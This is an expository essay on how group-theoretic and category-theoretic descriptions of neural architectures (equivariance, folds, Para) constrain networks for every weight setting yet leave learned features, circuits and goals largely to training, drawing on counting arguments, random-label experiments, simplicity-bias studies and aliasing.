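# Why algebraic descriptions of neural architectures say little about the functions trained networks learn

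## What is an algebraic description of a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. We can write it as f(θ, x), where x is the input (such as an image or a sentence, turned into numbers) and θ is all the parameters together. Most networks are chains of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of further weights called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture is the engineer's plan for how many layers there are, how wide they are, and which layers feed into which. It determines f but not the values of the parameters θ.

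Training determines the weights θ. The engineer chooses starting weights, usually at random, and supplies data and a loss, which is a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An optimiser computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The learned function is f(θ*, x), where θ* is the final weights, which stay fixed as the input x varies. The architecture, data, loss, optimiser and starting weights together make up the training set-up. Usually many functions fit the data equally well, and a set-up's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some of them rather than others.

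Most questions about a trained network concern the function it learned or how it computes that function. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A *circuit* is a part of the network whose weights carry out an identifiable computation on features, such as combining evidence for wheels and for windows into evidence for a car. A *learned goal* is an outcome that a trained agent keeps bringing about when its circumstances change, such as reaching the exit of a maze even after someone has moved the exit.

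An algebraic description is a set of equations that the network's function f satisfies. Some come from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and others from category theory, the mathematics of composition. An engineer can write them all down before training the network.

### Symmetry and tied weights

A group is a collection of transformations that one can carry out one after another and always undo, such as shifts of an image, rotations of a molecule, or reorderings of a set of points. A function f is *equivariant* under a group if transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g and every input x. For example, if a program marks where the cats are in a photograph, shifting the photograph should shift the marks by the same amount. *Invariance* is the special case in which the output stays the same, so that f(g·x) = f(x).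 A program that only reports whether there is a cat in the photograph should be invariant under shifts.

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, work through about the smallest example possible. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a linear layer with four weights, whose matrix has rows (w₁, w₂) and (w₃, w₄). The only transformation is to swap the pixels. Swapping first and then applying the layer gives the outputs

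w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ and w₃x₂ + w₄x₁.

Applying the layer first and then swapping gives

w₃x₁ + w₄x₂ and w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

These agree for every image only if w₄ = w₁ and w₃ = w₂, so the matrix must have rows (a, b) and (b, a). The symmetry reduces the four free weights to two, each used in two places. This reuse is called *weight tying*.

The derivation does not fix a or b. The layer copies the image when a = 1 and b = 0, swaps the pixels when a = 0 and b = 1, averages them when a and b are both one half, and responds only to their difference when a = 1 and b = −1. The symmetry requires only that the layer scale the sum and the difference of the pixels separately. It multiplies the sum by a + b and the difference by a − b. Training determines these two multipliers, and if either is zero, the layer discards the corresponding quantity.

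The same calculation works for larger images. For k pixels in a ring, a linear layer that commutes with shifts must have a matrix in which each row repeats the one above it, moved along by one place. Such a layer is a convolution, the kind of layer long used in image networks, and it has k free weights instead of k². Stacking equivariant layers preserves equivariance. If f₁ and f₂ both commute with g, then f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)). Applying ReLU to each pixel separately also preserves equivariance, so a deep network built from these layers is equivariant whatever its weights.

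Geometric deep learning is the research programme that designs architectures by choosing the symmetry group of the data and then solving the equivariance equation for the permitted layers. Solving it for shifts gives convolution. Permutations, which suit data with no natural order, lead to message passing (where the nodes of a graph exchange information with their neighbours) and self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models. Researchers have also derived layers this way for data on spheres and meshes.

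Gavranović and colleagues see limits to the equivariance-based method. It requires solving the equivariance equation, and for many groups no convenient way to do that is known. It mostly treats one linear layer at a time and gives little guidance on the choice of nonlinear function, which matters in practice. Above all, a group contains only reversible transformations, but much of what computers do is irreversible. For example, a program that finds the shortest path through a graph discards the longer ones, and no symmetry of the graph describes that step.

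### From equivariant layers to folds

Their remedy is category theory. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end compose, and every object has an arrow that does nothing. Sets and functions form a category, and so do vector spaces and linear maps. A group is also a category, with one object and one reversible arrow for each transformation. A *functor* maps one category to another, or to itself, and preserves composition.

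Algebraic descriptions of neural networks rely mainly on the idea of an *algebra homomorphism*. We can think of a functor F from sets to sets as a list of operations. An algebra for F is a set A together with a function from F(A) to A that performs those operations on A. A homomorphism from one algebra to another is a function f such that performing an operation and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then performing the operation.

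Equivariance fits this pattern. Let F(X) be the set of all pairs (g, x), where g is a group element and x is a piece of data. An algebra maps each pair to a transformed piece of data, g·x. This functor also comes with two standard rules. The first sends x to (e, x), where e is the transformation that does nothing, and the second merges (g, h, x) into (gh, x). A functor with rules of this kind is a *monad*. An algebra that respects these rules must satisfy e·x = x and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x, which is the definition of a group acting on data. The homomorphism condition then becomes f(g·x) = g·f(x). This example only restates geometric deep learning in more abstract terms, but the abstraction is useful because F can be replaced with other functors.

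Let F(X) now consist of either nothing at all or an item paired with an element of X. Lists form an algebra for this functor: "nothing" gives the empty list, and an item paired with a list gives a longer list with the item at the front. Any other algebra consists of a starting value r₀ and a combining rule r₁. A homomorphism f from lists into that algebra has to satisfy two equations:

- f(empty list) = r₀
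- f(item h followed by list t) = r₁(h, f(t))

Programmers call such a function a *fold*. It runs through the list and combines each item with the result so far. Adding an item to the front of a list can't be undone by adding more items, so these operations don't form a group, but the equations have the same form as those for equivariance. For trees, the equations are f(leaf a) = r₀(a) and f(a node with branches l and r) = r₁(f(l), f(r)). When r₁ is a small network with trained weights, the fold over lists is a simple recurrent network, and the fold over trees is a recursive network, which can process a parsed sentence phrase by phrase.

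Given r₀ and r₁, exactly one homomorphism, called a fold, exists from lists into the algebra they define. This theorem doesn't determine which function a trained recurrent network computes, because training has to find r₁, and different choices of r₁ give different folds. With r₀ = 0, if r₁ adds each item to the result so far, the list (3, 5, 2) yields 10. If r₁ ignores the item and adds one to the result, the list yields 3, its length. If r₁ keeps the larger of the item and the result, the list yields 5.

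Reversing the arrows gives functions that produce sequences instead of consuming them. Gavranović and colleagues treat the general recurrent network, which takes an input and gives an output at every step, as a trainable version of the Mealy machine, a standard kind of automaton. They also work out a simple linear example with no inputs. The state is a single number that starts at s, each output is w_o times the current state, and each new state is w_n times the old one. The outputs are then w_o·s, w_n·w_o·s, w_n²·w_o·s and so on, so two weights determine an infinite sequence of coefficients. Whether the outputs shrink toward zero, grow without bound or keep alternating in sign depends on w_n.

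### Para, where an arrow carries its weights

A neural network needs nonlinear maps as well as linear ones, and the account so far has left the weights implicit. Gavranović and colleagues include both nonlinear maps and weights by using Para, a construction defined in earlier work. An arrow from A to B in Para is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of possible weight settings and f : P × A → B is a function that takes a setting and an input and returns an output. Composing it with a second arrow (Q, g) from B to C applies one layer after the other. The result is the function g(q, f(p, a)), with weights in Q × P, so each layer keeps its own weights.

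Para also has arrows between arrows, called *reparameterisations*, which make it a 2-category. A reparameterisation is a function from a new set of weights to the weights of an existing network. Weight tying is the main example. Suppose a network takes two weight settings from the same set P, so that its weights lie in P × P. Supplying those weights through the copy map P → P × P, which sends p to (p, p), gives a network that uses a single setting p twice.

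For example, suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by one weight, so the network computes q·p·x. With independent weights, it can multiply x by any real number. Tying the weights, so that q = p, makes it compute p²·x. It can then no longer multiply x by a negative number, but it can still compute infinitely many functions. Measuring how much tying restricts networks in general requires counting the functions an architecture permits.

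A recurrent network applies the copy map at every step, so one cell with one set of weights processes the whole list. Gavranović and colleagues prove that their algebraic structure comes with a map that copies weights and another that discards them, so the usual practice of sharing weights over time follows from the definitions. They conjecture a more general result, an equivalence between single cells and the full networks obtained by unrolling them.

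An arrow in Para is a whole family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. *Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026), a chemistry paper that borrows the construction, describes the entire family as one arrow, "distinct from any particular trained instance".

### What the programme claims and what it hopes for

*Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, a position paper by researchers at the company Symbolica, Google DeepMind and the universities of Edinburgh and Cambridge, argues that no theory connects the two ways engineers describe networks. They describe them either from the top down, by the constraints a network should satisfy, or from the bottom up, by the sequence of operations that implements it. The researchers propose Para, with its algebras, as the connecting theory, and they expect it to show when weight tying is correct and to suggest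 new designs. They have good evidence for the proposal, since a single definition recovers graph networks, spherical convolutions, recurrent networks and recursive ones. They train no networks and don't need to, because their claim is about architectures.

They also conjecture that networks could learn verifiably correct logical argument or code, and that with the right choice of algebras, networks would be able to learn only well-typed functions (functions whose output is always of the declared kind). They eventually want to specify the kinds of argument a network may use to reach its conclusions, which they see as the path to AI that is "not merely explainable, but verifiable". According to CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024), Symbolica raised a large investment round soon after the paper appeared, based largely on applications of it.

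Part of this is sound. If an architecture can express only well-typed functions, then the trained network is well typed, and nobody has to inspect its weights to check. But a well-typed function can still be the wrong function. The same difficulty arises with fairness. According to the paper, an architecture can enforce invariance to a protected attribute such as ethnicity, but this covers only the transformation the engineer specified. If that transformation changes only the recorded attribute and the data also contain postcodes, a perfectly invariant network can still recover much of the attribute from the postcodes. Whether it does so depends on training. The claim about "the kinds of argument a network uses" is even harder to support, because it seems to be about circuits, and the paper has no definition that connects its algebras to circuits.

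In *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2024) make a bolder claim of this type. They place convolutional and recurrent networks in a category whose built-in logic is first-order, and argue that transformers need a larger category with a higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties as well as about things. They conclude that transformers are "higher-order reasoners". But a transformer belongs to the larger category because of its architecture, so one with random weights, which produces gibberish, belongs there too. Being a "reasoner" in this sense therefore cannot mean that the network reasons well, or at all.

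### Later work and trained weights

Since then, work in the programme has mostly widened the range of constraints that can be built into an architecture. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) extends equivariant layers from groups to categories in general. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) pursues verifiable AI by mapping logical theories into Para. A separate line of work describes gradient descent itself in categorical terms.

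One of the newer papers, *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026), does train networks, in this case to draw closed curves. The input is a word such as *abba*, in which each letter names a loop to trace, and the output is a cloud of points along the whole path. In the "transport" design, each letter has its own small network, and a fixed step joins the pieces in order. Drawing a long word therefore gives the same result as drawing its parts and joining them, whatever the weights and however long the word. Sargsyan proved this, checked the proof by computer, and describes such guarantees as "properties of the architecture, not of the learned weights".

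The design made a large difference to the trained networks. Sargsyan trained them on words of one or two letters and tested them on words of up to ten. For two circles that touch at a point, the transport design had an average error per letter of 0.054 at length ten, against 0.537 for a transformer. It put every segment on the correct circle, while the transformer did so for 14% of segments. Doubling the transformer's passes through the data reduced its error only to 0.491. These experiments are tiny (six training words, three random seeds) and the task suits the design, but they show that architecture can affect what a network does on inputs unlike its training data.

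They also show how little the guarantee covers. On the Klein bottle, a surface on which going round one loop reverses the direction of the other, the transport design still satisfied its joining equation exactly. But its error on words of ten letters was 0.84 when the letters were in sorted order and 1.52 when they were mixed, because nothing in the design kept track of the reversal. Adding a trained component for the reversal reduced the error on mixed words to 0.82. Even on the two circles, the transport design's error per letter rose from 0.002 at length two to 0.054 at length ten, possibly because every drawing has to fit into 64 points. Sargsyan's analysis predicts a constant error per letter. A transport network with random weights would also satisfy the joining equation, but its drawings would be meaningless.

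Sargsyan also states a theorem that no weight setting lets a network with softmax attention both build its output by joining parts and give equal outputs for words that count as equal, as *ab* and *ba* do on a torus. In attention, every position uses information from every other one, so changing the second half of a word affects how the network draws the first half. The proof requires this effect to reach the output, but it doesn't when the weights that carry content between positions are all zero. Because the theorem covers every weight setting θ, including these, it needs an extra assumption.

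In *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026) construct a formal logical theory for each feed-forward architecture with tied or fixed weights, computed in ordinary floating-point numbers. The theory's models, meaning the structures in which all its statements are true, are exactly the networks that satisfy the architecture's constraints. Every network of that design is therefore a model of the theory, whether or not it has been trained. Pugh and colleagues regard an architecture as a hypothesis about the structure of the data, and training as the search for the best account of the data under that hypothesis. They leave the part of the formalism that would single out this best model to future work.

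In an informal post, CyberCat Institute (2025) notes that category theorists who draw diagrams of deep learning usually draw architectures, and proposes drawing the objective instead. The post treats a network as if it could be any function, so that only the objective matters. In one example, an encoder is meant to turn each input into a spread of random codes, but it can satisfy the basic objective by shrinking the spread to nothing. The designer has to add a term to the objective to rule that out, which leaves the diagram of the encoder unchanged.

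Most of the guarantees above are statements that the function f(θ, x) has some property for every θ. Since θ* is one of the values of θ, the trained network has that property too, which is why the approach appeals to people who want guarantees. But a and b in the two-pixel layer, the rule r₁ inside a fold, and the shape that a letter's network draws all vary with θ, and the guarantees don't determine them. The remaining question is whether the guarantees determine a network's features, circuits and goals, or whether these also vary with θ.

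## How many functions does an architecture leave open?

A theorem of the form "for every θ, the function f(θ, ·) has property S" holds for whatever parameters training produces, even if the data are bad, the loss is badly chosen or the run is interrupted.

For the same reason, such a theorem cannot be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. If the architecture makes an image network commute with shifts, the network also did so before training, when its weights were random. Nor can the architecture alone show that a trained network must contain a wheel detector, because the same argument would apply to the network with random weights and to the same network trained to read handwriting. In general, if two weight settings of one architecture give networks with different features, circuits or goals, no theorem of this form implies which of them a trained network has.

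How much this matters depends on how many functions have property S. If only a few did, the architecture would nearly determine which function the network learns.

### One free choice per orbit

There are 2¹⁰ = 1024 strings of ten bits. A function that answers yes or no for each string has two choices per string, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, a number with 309 digits. Some of them are invariant under cyclic shifts, meaning that the answer stays the same when every bit moves along one place and the last bit moves to the front. Two strings are in the same *orbit* if repeated shifts turn one into the other. An invariant function must give the same answer for every string in an orbit, but its answers on different orbits can be chosen independently.

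Counting the functions therefore means counting the orbits. The string of all zeros and the string of all ones each form an orbit of one. The strings 0101010101 and 1010101010 form an orbit of two. Thirty other strings each consist of a five-bit block repeated twice, and they form six orbits of five. The remaining 990 strings form 99 orbits of ten. That makes 2 + 1 + 6 + 99 = 108 orbits and 2¹⁰⁸ invariant functions, or about 3 × 10³².

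The symmetry rules out all but one in every 2⁹¹⁶ functions. Those that remain still include "are there more ones than zeros?", "is the number of ones odd?" and every other assignment of answers to the 108 orbits. Symmetry does help with learning, because one labelled string determines the answer for its whole orbit, so 108 examples, one from each orbit, give as much information as all 1024. But if the examples come from only 60 orbits, the answers for the other 48 are undetermined. About 280 trillion invariant functions then fit the data perfectly, and the symmetry gives no reason to prefer any of them.

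A larger group leaves fewer functions. If the output cannot depend on the order of the bits, it can depend only on the number of ones, so there are 11 orbits and 2048 functions. A group large enough to merge all the strings into one orbit would leave only the two constant functions, "always yes" and "always no". Invariance alone can never single out a non-constant function, because the constant functions are invariant under every group.

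The same reasoning works for any group acting on a finite set of inputs. With q possible outputs, the number of invariant functions is q raised to the number of orbits. For an equivariant function, choosing the output for one member of each orbit determines the outputs for the rest. The chosen output must stay unchanged under every transformation that leaves that member unchanged. These counts assume a network big enough to express every function the symmetry allows. A small network expresses fewer, and which ones it misses depends on its size and its nonlinear functions as well as on the group.

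Much of this freedom is in a network's linear layers. The two-pixel layer had only two free multipliers, one for the sum of the pixels and one for their difference, but practical networks keep many numbers per pixel, called channels, to represent many features. With 64 input and 64 output channels, an equivariant two-pixel layer receives 64 sums and 64 differences. It can mix the sums with each other through any 64 × 64 matrix and the differences through another, but it can't mix sums with differences. That leaves 8,192 free weights, compared with 16,384 in an unconstrained layer.

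This is an instance of Schur's lemma, a basic theorem about *irreducible representations*, which are ways of writing a group's elements as matrices that cannot be split into smaller blocks. The sum and the difference of the pixels each correspond to one. By the lemma, an equivariant linear map cannot mix different kinds of irreducible representation, and between two copies of the same kind it can only multiply by a number (at least when we allow complex numbers). With m input copies and n output copies of one kind, these numbers form an n × m matrix, and the symmetry leaves every entry free. With many channels there are many copies, so the symmetry leaves most of the weights that combine features to training.

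### An invariant lender can still discriminate

The same kind of count shows how far postcodes can undermine the fairness guarantee that Gavranović and colleagues propose. They argue that an invariant network can draw inferences only from what is orthogonal to the protected attribute, and that this deals "at least partially" with unfairness.

A lender receives applications from two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. Each form records the applicant's group and one of two postcodes, north or south. In the north live 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The symmetry swaps the recorded group and leaves the postcode unchanged, so the four possible forms fall into two orbits, one per postcode. Exactly four decision rules are therefore invariant: approve everyone, approve nobody, approve only the north, or approve only the south. Approving only the north satisfies the symmetry but accepts 80% of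 group A and 20% of group B.

Suppose the lender trains on the decisions of earlier loan officers who approved group A and rejected group B. Approving only applicants from the north matches 80% of those decisions, while approving everyone matches half, so training will favour the discriminatory rule. Postcode and group are "orthogonal" in the sense that one can change either entry on the form without changing the other, but they are still correlated in the population.

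An engineer could ask for invariance under a transformation that changes the postcode along with the applicant's group. That would require a causal account of where each applicant would have lived in a different group, which group theory doesn't supply.

### A fold can store the whole list

The fold equations look more demanding than a symmetry because they prescribe how a function runs through its input, and some functions do fail them. Gibbons, Hutton and Altenkirch (2001), in *When is a function a fold or an unfold?*, prove that a function on lists is a fold exactly when, for any two lists on which it gives the same result, it still gives the same result after the same item is added to the front of both. Summing is a fold, since two lists with equal sums still have equal sums after a 5 is added to each. Deleting the first item is not a fold, because it turns both the empty list and the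 list (0) into the empty list, but after a 1 is added to the front of each, the results are the empty list and (0).

However, a network usually passes its state through a further layer, called a readout, before producing an output, and this removes the restriction. If the starting value is the empty list and the combining rule puts each item back at the front, the fold copies its input, and the readout can compute any function of that copy. Every function on lists is therefore a fold followed by a readout.

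Hutton's *A tutorial on the universality and expressiveness of fold* gives a less trivial example, a function that drops items from the front of a list while they meet some condition. This function isn't a fold, but it becomes one if the state holds both the answer and the list so far. Hutton credits Meertens (1992) with the general theorem that pairing any result with the list gives a fold.

With unlimited precision, a recurrent network can store an entire list of bits in a single number, using a simple rule. The state starts at 0, and the network reads the list from last bit to first, replacing the old state s with (2h + 1 + s)/4, where h is the bit it has just read. The list (1, 0) gives 13/16, which is 0.31 in base 4. The digit 3 stands for a one and the digit 1 for a zero, so the readout can recover the entire list from the digits.

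The form rules out functions only when the state or the combining rule is limited. Gibbons and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a binary tree is balanced, meaning that all its leaves are at the same depth. If the state is only the yes-or-no answer for each subtree, no combining rule works, because the rule receives "yes" and "yes" both for two subtrees of depth one, which make a balanced tree, and for subtrees of depths one and two, which don't. If the state also includes the depth, a suitable rule exists, even though the recursion is the same.

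The restriction is severe when the state is very small. With s possible states, there are s starting values, s²ˢ combining rules for bits, and 2ˢ yes-or-no readouts. Two states give at most 2 × 16 × 4 = 128 functions, even though the lists can be any length. These functions include checking whether the number of ones is odd, but not whether there are more ones than zeros, which requires a count that can keep growing. Limiting the combining rule can also exclude functions. If the rule can only add to the state a vector determined by the current item, the order of the list cannot affect the answer, however large the state is.

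Practical recurrent networks have finitely many states, since computers store numbers with finite precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the base-4 trick runs out of digits after about a dozen bits. But a state made of a thousand 16-bit numbers can still take up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ values, so many that a count like this one is little help in predicting what the network will learn.

### True labels and random labels

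The counts so far cover the functions an architecture can express, but training might reach only a few of them. A well-known experiment made that unlikely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again, keeping the architecture, optimiser and training settings the same.

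A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on its training images whether their labels were true or random. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a bigger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes. All of these Inception networks had the same kind of convolutional structure, whether they learned to recognise objects or memorised random data.

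Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each of its n hidden units switches on just before a different point. Setting the n output weights in order, from left to right, then fits one point at a time without changing the output at earlier points.

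Their results also contain evidence that architecture matters. A fully connected network with 1.7 million weights and no convolutions also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.39% on new images. Both networks could memorise, so an inability to memorise can't explain the convolutional network's higher score. The convolutional design made some of the functions that fit the data easier to reach than others.

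That is roughly how researchers read the experiment today. Classical learning theory guarantees that accuracy on training data carries over to new data if the set of functions a learner can return is small enough. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the experiment is consistent with this theory. The networks' set of functions is too large for the guarantee to apply, even counting only the functions that training can reach, because a learner with a small set could not have fitted the random labels. So an explanation of why networks generalise has to appeal to a preference among the functions that fit. An equivariance or fold theorem instead restricts the set of functions, which is a different kind of inductive bias.

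The usual proposal is that networks prefer simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this completes the explanation. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data the way classical theorems do for sets of functions. They also note that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only if the data are simple in the right language, which is an assumption about the data.

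### What an architecture can rule out

When the property S is an inability, "for every θ" is the right condition, because if no weight setting computes some function, no amount of data or training will produce it.

For example, a graph network that works by message passing cannot learn to detect triangles if every node starts in the same state. In each round, a node updates its state using its own state and the states of its neighbours. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. All twelve nodes therefore remain in the same state as each other after every round, and the network gives the same output for both graphs.

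The Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older procedure that compares graphs by repeatedly recolouring each node according to its neighbours' colours, fails on this pair for the same reason. In general, message-passing networks cannot separate any two graphs that the test cannot separate. An invariant function could tell the hexagon from the two triangles, because no reordering of the nodes turns one into the other and they therefore lie in different orbits, so the limit doesn't come from symmetry alone. Giving each node its own label at the start removes the obstacle, because the argument assumes identical starting states.

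For transformers, the known limits come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that solve them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a theorem that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 about transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the input length. Circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute the result of a single pass through such a transformer. These circuits have a fixed depth and at most polynomially many gates in the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority vote and can take any number of inputs. Without the majority gates, the class is the weaker AC⁰.

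The class depends on precision. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), fixed-depth transformers with enough blank positions added to their input can compute exactly the functions in AC⁰ if precision is constant and exactly those in TC⁰ if it grows, even when the layers get wider with the input. Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd, is provably outside AC⁰. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists parity and majority as impossible for transformer encoders with "hard" attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions.

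These results are substantial but easy to overinterpret. Claims that a transformer can't solve certain problems in one pass assume that those problems, which circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, lie outside TC⁰. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) states that the existence of such problems is a conjecture. The theorems also concern inputs of growing length. For strings of ten bits, membership in TC⁰ excludes none of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, since a fixed circuit can store all the answers. A model that writes out intermediate steps makes many passes, so the limit on one pass doesn't carry over to the whole computation.

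A trained network may also fail to learn a function that its architecture can express. Parity is in TC⁰, because majority gates can count. Yet *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports experiments on parity and similar functions in which transformers are so strongly biased towards simple functions that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which the transformers fail to learn. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls it a central challenge to relate expressivity theorems to the behaviour of real trained models.

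### Some functions are far more likely than others

The most serious objection to arguing from counts is that counting treats all functions alike. A single layer that computes w·x permits exactly the same functions as the two-layer network q·p·x with untied weights. But if every weight is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, the multiplier of x falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8% of the time in the first network and about 22% of the time in the second. Knowing which functions each network permits is not enough to predict this difference.

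*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each weight setting to the function it produces. An arrow in Para already contains this map. It does not include a probability distribution over the weights, and theorems that hold for every θ don't need one.

One experiment used a network that read seven bits and gave a yes-or-no answer, with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The network could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. From the resulting curve, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. By the formula they fitted, the most common function appears about once in 90 draws, whereas under a uniform choice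 each function would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of 128 answers.

It is harder to establish whether this preference causes good generalisation, because that requires varying the preference while keeping the rest of the network the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using networks with the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU, in which larger starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance. On simple targets, the networks with small starting weights generalised well,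 and those with large starting weights did significantly worse. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

The weaker preference was still strong in absolute terms. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions remained about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. The preference failed because complex functions are so numerous. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity receives a similar share of the total probability. If the probability falls a little more slowly with K, complex functions take almost all of it.

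Mingard and colleagues attribute the distribution over functions to the architecture, but their two kinds of tanh network have the same architecture and differ only in the scale of their starting weights, so the distribution should be attributed to the training set-up. The scale made hardly any difference in ReLU networks, so the choice of nonlinear function matters too. *Sometimes less is more* also mentions networks that favour complex functions because of specially designed activation functions. The measure of simplicity is also open to question. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which discusses this line of work, argues that any predictor we can build depends on a particular computable measure of description length, so its preference for simplicity is not objective.

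Nobody trains a network by random draws, either. The optimiser may still matter little if most of the weight settings that fit the data generalise well, an idea known as the volume hypothesis. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Random guessing would almost never find a setting that fits hundreds of images, so they used a random walk that steers away from accuracies it has already visited often.

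The table below shows the test accuracies of their base network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The second column gives the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training images | Random settings that fit | Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
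| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

With 600 images, a typical random weight setting that fits the data classifies three quarters of new digits correctly, without an optimiser. A labelling chosen uniformly from all those that fit would get about 10% right. The architecture therefore contributes a great deal, because it gives some functions a larger share of the weight settings than others. The optimiser also contributes, most of all when data are scarce, and at 600 images full gradient descent was still 13.5 points ahead of the random settings that fit. The gap generally narrowed with more data across three architectures and two data sets, though Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from those in ordinary use.

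## Do networks have the symmetries they were designed for, and do others learn them?

The proof that convolutions commute with shifts assumes that pixels leaving one side of the image come back on the other. Shifting a photograph instead removes pixels at one border and brings in new ones at the opposite border, and a network has to fill in values beyond the borders, often with zeros. The proof also covers only shifts by whole pixels, while real objects can move by half a pixel. An image network therefore has its designed symmetry only approximately, and other parts of the network can weaken it much further.

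### How a layer can move an image backwards

Most image networks shrink the image between layers to save computation. The simplest way is to keep every second pixel. If 1 is white and 0 is black, a row that reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes all white (1, 1, 1, 1). If the row first shifts by one pixel, a barely visible change, it becomes all black (0, 0, 0, 0).

This is an extreme case of *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for the available pixels turns into a coarser one. Take a wave that completes three cycles on a ring of eight pixels:

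1, −0.7, 0, 0.7, −1, 0.7, 0, −0.7

Keeping every second pixel leaves 1, 0, −1, 0, a wave with a single cycle. Shifting the original wave one pixel to the right before shrinking it gives −0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0.7. If shrinking were equivariant, the one-cycle wave would also have moved right by an eighth of the ring, and every value would have the opposite sign: 0.7, 0.7, −0.7, −0.7.

The reason is that on N pixels, a wave with n cycles takes the same values as one with n − N cycles. On four pixels, for example, three cycles look like −1 cycle, or one cycle running in the opposite direction, so moving the fine wave right moves the coarse one left. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, prove that each wave's contribution to the error grows with the square of the gap between its true and apparent number of cycles, so waves that the smaller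 image can still represent contribute nothing.

Nonlinear functions cause aliasing too. Squaring each pixel or applying ReLU to it commutes with whole-pixel shifts, but both operations create finer waves than the input contained. Squaring the three-cycle wave produces six cycles, too many for eight pixels to represent, so the squared values 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 have only two cycles. Moving the original wave right by half a pixel moves these two cycles left by a pixel and a half.

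Engineers can reduce the problem without giving up convolutions. BlurPool, for example, blurs the image before shrinking it, which removes waves too fine for the smaller grid.

### Measuring the symmetry of trained networks

To find out how much symmetry real networks have, Gruver and colleagues used the *Lie derivative*, which measures how fast a function departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. Let g_t be a transformation of size t, such as a shift by t pixels. Apply it to the input, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and see how quickly the result changes at t = 0:

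Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t · x) ] at t = 0

A classifier's scores should stay the same when its input is transformed, so there is no change in the output to undo. A small rotation of a point (u, v) in the plane changes u at the rate −v and v at the rate u. The function u² + v² is invariant because it changes at the rate 2u(−v) + 2v(u) = 0, while the function u is not invariant because it changes at the rate −v.

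The *local equivariance error* is the squared size of this derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs. If the derivative is zero for every input and every direction of transformation, the function is equivariant under every transformation that can be built from small steps. In practice the error is nonzero and describes the function's behavior under small transformations, such as shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

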